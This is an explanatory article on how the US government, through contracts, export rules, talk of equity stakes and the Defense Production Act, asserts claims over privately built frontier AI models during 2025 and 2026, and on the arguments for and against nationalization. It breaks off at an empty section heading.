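# "American AI": how the United States claims frontier models as a national asset, and what that does to the companies that build them

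## What it can mean for a nation to own an AI model

The United States government uses the phrase "American AI" to lay claim to artificial intelligence (AI) models that private companies build and own, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies wrote conditions for such models into contracts, excluded one developer from defense work, restricted exports, weighed in on releases and promoted sales abroad, while President Donald Trump talked about the government taking shares in the companies. These actions gave the government several partial claims on frontier models, but not ownership in the ordinary sense. Telling these claims apart requires some understanding of what can be owned.

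### What a developer holds

A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers. To train one, the developer starts with a program that contains billions of numbers, feeds it text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the program's answers. The final numbers are called weights, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. The weights are stored in computer files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

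For that reason, most US frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on servers that they or a partner control, and sell access. A customer types a question into an app, or the customer's software sends it through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate with each other. The model runs in the seller's data center and sends back only the answer. The seller can therefore refuse a customer, forbid a use, or switch the service off. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up most of that control once the first person does.

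Running a model also costs money, because every answer takes computing power. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. The bills can be large enough for a company to ration use. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported that Salesforce, a business software company, had put monthly token caps on its staff.

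A model is an odd kind of property because its weights can be in two countries at once, and a thief can copy them while the owner keeps the original. That makes a model harder to guard and keep track of than a gold reserve. But weights are of little use without chips and electricity, so arguments about who owns American models often turn into arguments about Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips.

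### The companies and the claimants

Few companies are involved. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build frontier models. Microsoft develops models and sells cloud computing. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 on matters such as safety audits.

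Four parts of the government are the main claimants, and they don't always want the same thing. The White House issues executive orders, which direct federal agencies, and negotiates with company heads in person. The Defense Department is a customer that can set terms or buy elsewhere. The Commerce Department both controls and promotes exports. Congress writes the laws the others rely on, and in December 2026 advocates and some AI executives were still pressing it to legislate on frontier models.

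On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted as both promoter and regulator of AI exports. It named the first 33 business groups that it would help to sell American AI abroad, and it issued a rule that CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes as tightening sales of AI chips to third-party data centers overseas. Anthropic has also received mixed treatment from the government. Early in 2026 the Defense Department excluded it as a supplier, but by November the administration was preparing to name it among more than two dozen AI "national champions", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*.

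### Five rights inside the word "ownership"

The owner of an ordinary business can do several things with it, within the law. For a frontier model it helps to list them separately:

1. Title: holding legal ownership of the weights, or of the company through its shares.
2. Use: deciding what people may do with the model.
3. Access: deciding who gets the model, and when.
4. Export: deciding whether the model may leave the country.
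5. Income: taking a share of the money it earns.

Somebody can hold one of these without the others. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposed that governments hold small stakes in AI companies through a walled-off public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended. The fund would have title to shares and collect income but have almost no say over the models. By contrast, a "golden share" lets its holder veto certain company decisions, however little money the share represents. The US government has one in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

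A government can collect income from the AI industry without owning shares in it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published licensing terms under which part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China goes to the government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* puts the government's part at an estimated 15 to 20 percent. The rule does not apply to income from models.

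Of the rights of ownership, a contract most directly affects use. Developers publish usage policies that prohibit customers from using their models in certain ways. A government contract may instead contain an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's policy prohibits. The law, rather than the company, then sets the limits on the government's use, without any change in who owns the company.

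Access is partly a commercial matter, since sellers choose their customers and may give some of them a new product early. It becomes a matter of state when officials influence the choice. The most far-reaching proposal for this came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Under his scheme, authorities could stop the training or release of models above certain levels of capability if adequate safety guarantees were missing, even if they had not identified an immediate danger. Amodei also suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to develop further capabilities, which would limit the company's access to its own product.

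It is hard to define what counts as exporting a model. The clearest case is copying the weights to a server abroad. But a customer in another country can also query a model that never leaves the United States. US law even treats giving a foreign engineer access to controlled technology in a California office as a "deemed export", though nothing has crossed a border. A rule about export can therefore quickly become a rule about access. Chip policy has run into the same difficulty. According to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The authorities are worried about who rents the computing power, wherever the chips are.

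The table compares the government's instruments with these rights. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts.

| Instrument | Right it reaches | How far |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms, such as any lawful use | Use | Covers the government's own use, if the company signs |
| Supply chain risk designation | Use and access, through pressure | Costs the company business; transfers no right to the state |
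| Export order or licence requirement | Export; access for foreigners | Leaves title with the company |
| Influence over releases | Access | Amodei's blocking power is only a proposal |
| Shareholding | Title and income | Reaches use and access only with votes or a veto |
| Cut of chip sales to China | Income | Chips only |
| Sales promotion abroad | Export, by easing it | Company keeps all five rights |

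The last row covers help with sales, which takes nothing away from anyone, but it belongs in the table because the government selects who gets the help. Stan reports that chosen groups get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A government that decides whose exports go quickly has some hold over exports in general. Selection gives access to government support but not an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*.

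The word "American" can also mean less than any of the five. In US procurement guidance, an American AI system is one that a company develops and produces in the United States. This describes the system's origin and by itself gives the government no power over the model.

### Nationalization and soft nationalization

Nationalization means that the state takes legal ownership of a company or its assets. As sole owner, the state would normally acquire the other four rights along with title. Soft nationalization means that the state gains control through contracts, licences, security rules or small shareholdings, while ownership stays private.

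The second term comes out of a 2024 debate about where US policy was heading. Some writers expected Washington to gather frontier AI into one state-run project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The best known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Researchers in AI governance replied that the government could get what it wanted without owning the companies.

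1. Private US companies build the leading models, and these will come to matter for military power and national security.
2. The government will not accept a threat to its technological lead, so it will seek control.
3. The control it needs is limited. It cares about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping the technology from China, and much less about how a bank or a school uses a chatbot.
4. A takeover would be very expensive. Several of the parent companies were already worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI laboratories were tangled up with the rest of the business, and shareholders and courts would resist. It might also damage the competition that had put the United States ahead.
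5. Cheaper tools exist for nearly every security purpose, from audits and customer checks to security rules and part-ownership. The government will therefore reach for them one by one as its worries grow, and full ownership will come last, if it comes at all.

Much depends on step 3, which critics quickly challenged. They argued that a government convinced it faced superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would go beyond limited control. It would get around the legal and financial obstacles, and the result would be nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. The researchers replied mainly that politicians were years away from seeing AI like that, and that the government would be using the smaller tools in the meantime. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means the forecast covers only a period and may not hold for the end state.

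So far events have mostly followed the gradual path. Different agencies have made federal claims on frontier models piecemeal, and reports of government shares in the leading developers describe only discussions. The argument was less accurate about motive, because it treated ownership chiefly as an expensive route to control, while the 2026 discussion of shares has been largely about income. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. According to Mint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund so that the public could share in the growth. If the aim were to control how soldiers use OpenAI's models, a contract would work better than a 5 percent stake.

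Some writers use the words more broadly. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on public contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as the start of nationalization, and concludes that for AI it has already begun. This usage helps show how the steps add up, but it puts a research subsidy and a seizure under the same name. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) likewise uses "nationalize" to describe an administration interested in stakes. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for nationalization in the narrow sense because the technology is too dangerous to leave to a few rich men. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes state control with or without ownership.

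### Main steps, July 2025 to December 2026

By November 2026 the administration was writing "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI", so the export programme appears under two names.

- 23 July 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14320, on promoting exports of the "American AI technology stack".
- August 2025: The government takes a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.
- 21 October 2025: The Commerce Department launches the export programme, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.
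- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the rule that gives the government a cut of certain chip sales to China.
- Early 2026: The Defense Department excludes Anthropic as a supply chain risk; two court rulings follow.
- 1 April 2026: The export programme opens for applications, and the International Trade Administration (2026) later counts 78.
- 5 June 2026: Trump says the government may take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
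- June 2026: The Commerce Department issues an export order against two Anthropic models.
- Early July 2026: Reports appear that OpenAI has discussed a 5 percent government stake.
- September 2026: Six technology company heads sign the voluntary accord with Trump.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department names the first 33 export groups.
- 16 November 2026: The department tightens chip exports and revokes the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025.
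- Late November 2026: Trump says it is "probably not too late" for a government stake in Nvidia.
- 30 November 2026: The export programme opens to applications for single deals.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes that authorities be able to block models.
- 3 December 2026: The Senate Banking Committee questions Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

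## Arguments for and against treating frontier models as national assets

People who want the US government to have a claim on frontier models give four main arguments: that the models are too dangerous to leave to private judgment, that the public helped to make them, that elected officials should decide how the country uses them, and that American companies owe their country help against China. Someone can accept one of these and reject the rest, and the arguments support claims to different rights. For example, a government that fears theft needs a say over access and export, but income alone would be enough to pay the public for its contribution.

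### Security

The best-known security argument comes from Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter in the essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In outline:

1. Superintelligence will decide which countries hold military power, and a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
2. A private company cannot protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service that makes stealing them its first priority.
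3. No chief executive or company board should command the country's most powerful weapon. Democracies leave that to elected governments.
4. The government must therefore take charge of building superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner thought that real protection would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure government rooms and, eventually, physical defense of the data centers. He gave the laboratories 12 to 24 months before they leaked key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run a superintelligence project, China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it has had influence in Washington, where the US-China Economic and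 Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Aschenbrenner called his main claim a prediction rather than a recommendation, though the chapter also makes many recommendations. He expected a somber mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily literal nationalization. The Defense Department might deal with the laboratories as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses, as Boeing did when it turned its bomber technology into the 707 airliner.

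The Boeing comparison weakens the case for government ownership, because Boeing built bombers for the state while its shareholders kept the company. To prevent theft, the government can require vetting, monitoring and guards from a private contractor. To command a model, it needs authority over how the military and others use it. It can do both without owning the weights or the company.

Aschenbrenner replied that regulation would be too slow. He imagined leaders who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. An agency that spends years writing standards is no use to them. This is a fair point if progress is that fast, and the argument for anything beyond regulation depends on it. Even then, the leaders in his example need only the power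 to make a company obey an order. The blocking power that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would be a mild version of this, and it would leave every company in private hands.

The nuclear comparison that Aschenbrenner uses throughout also has a problem. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, a pro-growth newsletter essay, argues that such comparisons usually obscure more than they explain. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies may help make the components of a nuclear weapon but may never possess an assembled one. That rule works because nobody needs a warhead for civilian purposes. A model has no separate military part to lock away, because the same weights that help a bank find and repair its software flaws can help a thief find them. To reserve the dangerous uses for itself, the government would have to control what each user may ask, whether or not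 it owned the weights.

The obvious alternative to a government project is regulation, which the economics writer Noah Smith raises in the title of his Noahpinion piece *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal published by Vanderbilt University's policy center, proposes instead that the government build its own models alongside private ones. Sitaraman and Pascal share part of Aschenbrenner's worry. If a dangerous system emerges, they want public employees to encounter it before corporate engineers do, because the government can keep it in a classified facility, has less commercial reason to release it early, and has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. Their proposal would give the government expertise and a second source of supply, but it would not protect the weights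 on private companies' servers, which Aschenbrenner thought was reason enough for a government project.

### Public contribution

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the case for a public claim on the companies' wealth in a New York Times op-ed at the start of June 2026. His reasoning comes to this:

1. The companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research that generations of people produced.
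2. They took this material, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026) quotes him, "without acknowledgment, without compensation".
3. People who supply what a business cannot do without deserve a share of what it earns.
4. The public should therefore own part of the companies.

The idea of collecting that share in stock came from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*. In a December 2025 article in the Columbia Journal of Tax Law, they left the rate to politicians but said it should give the public an adequate voice in corporate decisions, compensate the workers and creators whom AI injures, and drive away little private investment. Two of these three tests concern harm the companies may do, which is a separate justification from the material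 the companies used, since a company that trained only on data it had paid for could still put people out of work.

The usual objection is that every business draws on roads, schools, public research and other people's ideas, so the same argument would give the state a share of nearly everything. A drug company relies on published biology, for example, and a novelist relies on earlier novels. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, compares Sanders's op-ed to Barack Obama's 2012 remark to business owners, "you didn't build that", and responds that "influence does not create ownership".

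Sanders's defenders can reply that AI companies copied whole works on an enormous scale and used them to build their products, which is more specific than relying on a common culture. Even Reason concedes that AI's use of intellectual property has been "rapid and public in ways that invite scrutiny". This narrower argument is much stronger, but it means the companies owe the writers, artists and programmers whose work they copied, and a federal fund that pays every citizen would be an odd way to repay them. Many of them aren't American. Altman has spoken of "the learnings of humanity", and if that describes the material, a novelist in France has as good a claim as one in Ohio but would get nothing from a US fund.

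A claim based on public money is easier to trace than one based on culture. Sitaraman and Pascal, following the economist Mariana Mazzucato, credit federal research programs with much of the country's technological progress. Where the government has paid a company directly, it can ask for something in return, as it did when it turned grants already promised to Intel into a stake in the company. This claim is weaker for frontier models because spending on AI infrastructure has been largely private. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, describes that spending as a private stimulus program for the whole economy.

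Perhaps the argument includes more than it needs, because a government can tax a business without proving that it helped to build it. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) preferred to tax the energy that AI companies use and to have the government build public AI. An energy tax would raise money for the public without making the government a part-owner of the companies it regulates. It would also avoid a constitutional dispute over whether a tax that takes half of a company's stock is a confiscation.

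### Democratic authority

After Anthropic refused the Defense Department's contract terms in early 2026, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, became the most prominent critic of its position. His essay *Anthropic and Alignment* makes two arguments that other writers have sometimes run together. The first is about power. Thompson holds that states prevail by force, and he notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson writes, "the U.S. would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber 2026). This may well be right as a forecast of how states behave, and it gives a company a prudent reason to yield, but it does not show that the state's demand is a good one.

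The other argument is about legitimacy, and it deserves more attention:

1. Powerful AI will shape decisions about war, surveillance and public safety.
2. Such decisions belong to people whom voters can remove.
3. Voters elect the president and Congress. Nobody elected Amodei.
4. Officials should therefore decide what the models may do, and executives should not.

Altman took much the same view when he answered questions on X in early March 2026. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he put a democratically elected government above unelected companies and said he dreaded a world in which AI companies act as if they were more powerful than the state. Yet he also pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, since that would violate the Constitution, and he called the government's treatment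 of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". So if Congress legalized mass surveillance and the courts upheld the law, the executive who spoke most strongly for deference would still refuse to carry it out, though he is unelected himself.

His exception shows where the argument is weakest. Elected officials speak with the most authority when they have considered a use and passed a law about it, but Congress has never considered much of what a frontier model can do. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, mentions the "data broker loophole", through which the government gets data about citizens that it could not otherwise obtain. An analyst might need months to make sense of such records by hand. A model could work through them for millions of people, a use that voters have never had the chance to approve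 or reject. When a contract allows any lawful use, the government can use the model in any way the law does not prohibit, and an unelected official in the executive branch usually decides.

Thompson seems to have seen this. He concluded his essay, as quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, by writing that the answer lies in "new laws and through strengthening accountable oversight". That supports action by Congress more than it supports a department making demands before Congress has acted.

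Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who defended Anthropic, objected to the argument on principle. He thinks people may care about both who makes a decision and what it would lead to, and that weighing the two is not hypocrisy. A citizen can believe in civilian control of the military and still be glad when a supplier turns down a particular order.

Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the Defense Department could have canceled Anthropic's contract and chosen another vendor. A company that declines to sell does not govern anyone if the customer can go elsewhere, but the customer may have no alternative. Sitaraman and Pascal give the example of Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine US policy in a war. While several companies sell comparable models, a refusal is an inconvenience to the government.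 If one company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would work as a veto, and the democratic argument for overriding it would be much stronger.

### Too much power for one president

In practice, a claim on behalf of elected officials is often a claim on behalf of the White House. Thierer mainly fears that a government with influence over AI companies would use it to influence what their models say. He cites the Trump administration's use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and the threats that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made against broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer sees no reason why a president who can pressure a steel company and broadcasters would leave chatbots alone, when millions of people get information from them.

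Similar worries exist inside Trump's camp. On the morning of 5 June 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government and might end in a Chinese-style social credit system. Trump floated government stakes anyway hours later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

Huddleston and DeHaven also argue that government ownership could divide officials' loyalties. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's shares, and a purchasing office might favor the company the government partly owns over a smaller rival. Thierer supports this concern with the story of Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran airline regulation under President Jimmy Carter, concluded that his own agency protected the airlines from competition, and helped abolish it.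 But the government regulated those airlines without owning them, which is what many opponents of ownership propose for AI, so the example supports his case less clearly than he suggests. Thierer can answer that he wants general rules rather than a special AI agency, but the story still counts against some of his allies.

Aschenbrenner considered the danger of too much state power. He argued that the United States already has armed forces that could seize control of the country, and that courts, laws, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. But the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he said, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thought a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, so he considered leaving the technology in private hands the greater gamble. Congress had not known about the Manhattan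 Project, and he suggested that this time the Senate should confirm the key officials.

These checks work best on a large, visible programme. A national project would cost trillions of dollars, by Aschenbrenner's own estimate, and Congress would have to approve the money. Soft nationalization can happen without a vote. Huddleston and DeHaven note that the administration has made its existing share deals without clear government-wide statutory authority. So soft nationalization, though it looks more moderate, may give a president more freedom to act alone.

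### Rivalry with China

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body, concluded that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. Most people in Washington accept some version of that. The argument for a claim on private companies adds several steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain military and economic power over its rivals.
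2. A handful of private companies hold the American lead.
3. Those companies depend on the protection of the United States and could not withstand a hostile state alone.
4. They therefore owe the nation their help, and the government may insist on it.

Aschenbrenner drew the most far-reaching conclusion from this, that the government should gather the best scientists and every available chip into one effort. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, has stated the duty more bluntly, as a warning. According to Futurism, he told a technology conference in March 2026 that if Silicon Valley takes everyone's white-collar jobs and turns its back on the military, nationalization will follow. Musk replied online, "Good point." Karp, who was not asking for nationalization himself, said in June that momentum was with the people who wanted it, and that he had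 been telling other technology chiefs for six months that it was coming.

Thierer agrees that the rivalry with China matters but opposes a centralized programme. He argues that the United States leads because many companies compete and take risks, and that centralizing development would copy the Chinese system and throw away this advantage. Huddleston and DeHaven question whether there is a race at all, since AI development has no finish line. Their objection is a serious problem for the nationalizers, because governments justify emergency powers on the grounds that the emergency will end, and a contest without an end would justify those powers permanently.

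Sitaraman and Pascal challenge the belief that the country should trust its biggest technology companies to win for it. They doubt that a few dominant firms innovate better than a regulated, competitive market. Defenders of such firms cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, but AT&T was heavily regulated, and that regulation guaranteed the profits that paid for the research. They also don't think that companies always act in the national interest. Most of the big technology companies operate in China, rely on it for hardware, or have tried to enter its market. A company that earns money in both countries will sometimes have interests that differ from Washington's, which is why export controls exist.

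This undercuts premise 4. The government would not need to insist if companies reliably put the nation first, and if they don't, rules would work better than talk of what they owe. The size of the American lead also matters. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) puts the gap between the leading laboratories and their open-source and Chinese competitors at only a few months. If that is right, a state that seized OpenAI would gain an advantage lasting only until the next round of releases.

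### What the nationalizers propose

Schneier and Sanders favor nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. Their essay of August 2026 argues that the two companies may never earn a lasting profit, because models lose their value within months of release, customers are learning to economize, and competitors give similar models away. Under their plan, the government would turn the research side into something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and run the data centers as utilities, like water or electricity, some of them under local or regional ownership. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would have to accept civil service pay or leave. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none of them had to absorb a company the size of OpenAI.

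Their plan calls for public ownership so that the public controls the models instead of shareholders. It has little to do with the security argument, and they regard AGI as a fanciful goal that the government should drop. The plan also avoids most of the dispute over compensation, since shares in a failed company are worth very little. But a failing company would also be losing staff and customers, and they assume that enough of both would remain for the government to have something to rescue.

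Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to seize AI companies without waiting for them to fail and without paying their owners. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) is a longer version of his October column, which many readers had taken for a call to bail the companies out. It says the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defense supplies, and calls the issue a question of sovereignty. Ackerman accepts that AI is a security matter, describing it as a weapon of mass destruction, but he distrusts the security agencies as well as the companies and objects to AI becoming embedded in those agencies. That leaves a gap in his argument, because a president who used a defense law to seize an AI company would probably put it to defense work.

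Altman's position is less clear. In March 2026, around the time of his remarks on deference, he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not look very likely as things were going. He may sincerely doubt private control, or he may have felt safe saying so because he expects nobody to act on it. His private conversations suggest that he was at least considering limited public ownership. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had proposed a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders published his plan, and had outlined a public wealth fund in April.

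### How the companies' own language became a claim on them

The companies did a lot to persuade Washington that they were national assets. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), argued that breaking up American technology giants would let Chinese ones dominate. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-chair of the National Security Commission on AI, said in 2021 that "China's not busy stopping things because of regulation", and in 2023 that companies should write the rules for AI because policymakers could not. Sitaraman and Pascal cite both men as examples of the familiar argument that restraining leading American companies helps China.

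Altman used the same argument to ask for support. His July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI controlled by authoritarian governments. He called for public-private partnerships to build infrastructure that would give US firms more computing power, for joint work on security, and for a foreign commercial policy suited to AI. He also opposes the heavier regulation that Amodei favors. SiliconANGLE reports that he thinks it would make the industry give up liberty for safety.

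Altman asked in an op-ed who would control the future of AI. Less than two years later, Sanders asked in his own op-ed who would "own and control that future", and answered that the public should, through a fund with voting shares and seats on company boards. Both men think AI is too important to leave to ordinary commerce, but Altman concludes that the government should help the companies, while Sanders concludes that the companies should give the public a share. The national-interest argument does not by itself settle which of them is right.

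AI companies' warnings about danger have also encouraged support for government control. Thierer links the renewed interest in nationalization to Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Thompson took his nuclear comparison from Amodei. Ackerman opened his October column with a bill Anthropic had drafted, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He read this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But publishing such a threshold suggests that a model this dangerous might exist, and some readers will conclude that no private company should have one.

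Karp sees a similar risk in how companies talk about jobs. A chief executive may raise his company's share price by telling investors that AI let him fire two-thirds of his staff, when he actually fired them because a competitor was beating him. Karp says such an executive "might as well just go sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto". Voters hear this claim too, and they don't gain from a higher share price.

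Schneier and Sanders suspect that some companies would welcome a government shareholder anyway, because they expect to get back more in favorable policy than they give up in stock. That could be a bad deal for the public, which would own part of a business that its government had a reason to protect from competition.

Requests for government support carry a further risk for the companies, as Intel's case shows. Intel received grants to build up American chip production, and the government later decided to take shares in exchange for them. Frontier developers can still say that private investors paid for most of what they have. Each public-private partnership along the lines of Altman's 2024 proposal would weaken that argument and give a future administration a specific sum to cite when it asked for something in return.

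## Laws that could force a developer to serve the state or give up control

Even if the public deserves a claim on frontier models, a president can force an unwilling developer to obey only with an act of Congress or a power the Constitution grants. Congress has never passed a law for taking over an AI company. Several existing laws, mostly passed between 1946 and 1977, let a president direct private industry in an emergency or keep dangerous knowledge secret, but government lawyers would have to interpret one of these broadly to cover AI.

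In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) sorted such laws by how useful they would be for overseeing frontier models. They considered the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers especially promising, but thought a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

### Priority orders and allocation

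Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, at the start of the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. Its strongest powers are in Title I, which lets the president do two different things.

One power under the Defense Production Act lets the Defense Department place priority orders, which a supplier must fill before other customers' orders. A developer short of computing power would have to serve the department before a bank, for example, and the Act protects the developer if the bank sues over the delay. The department routinely places such orders, including for software, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A priority order gets the government the same product other customers get, only sooner.

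The other power goes much further. The president may require a company to accept a contract, and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for the national defense. The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories, and both Trump and Biden used it in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Courts have had few chances to decide how far it goes. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents have barely used it since Korea. A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for the person responsible.

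### Can the Act compel a version the company does not sell?

This became a practical matter in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, divides the problem by what the government demands.

If the government wanted the existing model without the usage policy, it would argue that the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The company would argue that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can normally turn away a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, so the government would do better to rely on the allocation power, because the statute expressly lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither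 side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favors the government.

Winning that point might gain the government less than it hoped. Developers train their models to decline some requests, and a model will still decline them even if the contract doesn't restrict its use. To change that, the government would have to order the company to retrain the model.

The government has a weaker case for forcing a company to retrain a model, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Baker notes that federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can force a company to make things it does not ordinarily make, but he can't find that power clearly stated in the Act. The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Under the "major questions" doctrine,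 courts also doubt that Congress meant to grant a vast power in vague words. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

In the closest case, the FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused because the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act does let the government compel companies, so the government would start from a better position than the FBI did. It would also face a new objection under the First Amendment, which generally forbids forcing a company to express values it rejects. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove the model's limits may do that. The Supreme Court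 has said that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but it has not decided whether training is.

An order to drop contract terms could therefore go either way, while an order to retrain would probably fail unless Congress amended the Act.

### Demands for information

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony as needed to administer the Act. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of very large models tell the government about their training runs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose their cybersecurity protections and safety test results, among other things. Developers also had to report who held the model weights and how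 they protected them, but did not have to hand the weights over.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly. It never finished the rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Biden's use of the Act still makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But requiring a company to submit a model for the government's approval goes much further than requiring it to report a safety test. An analysis in Lawfare argues that a president would be "hard pressed to find a clear hook" in the Act for compulsory vetting of a model that has little direct connection with a particular defense effort. Many Republicans called even Biden's reporting requirement overreach.

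### Is the Act still in force?

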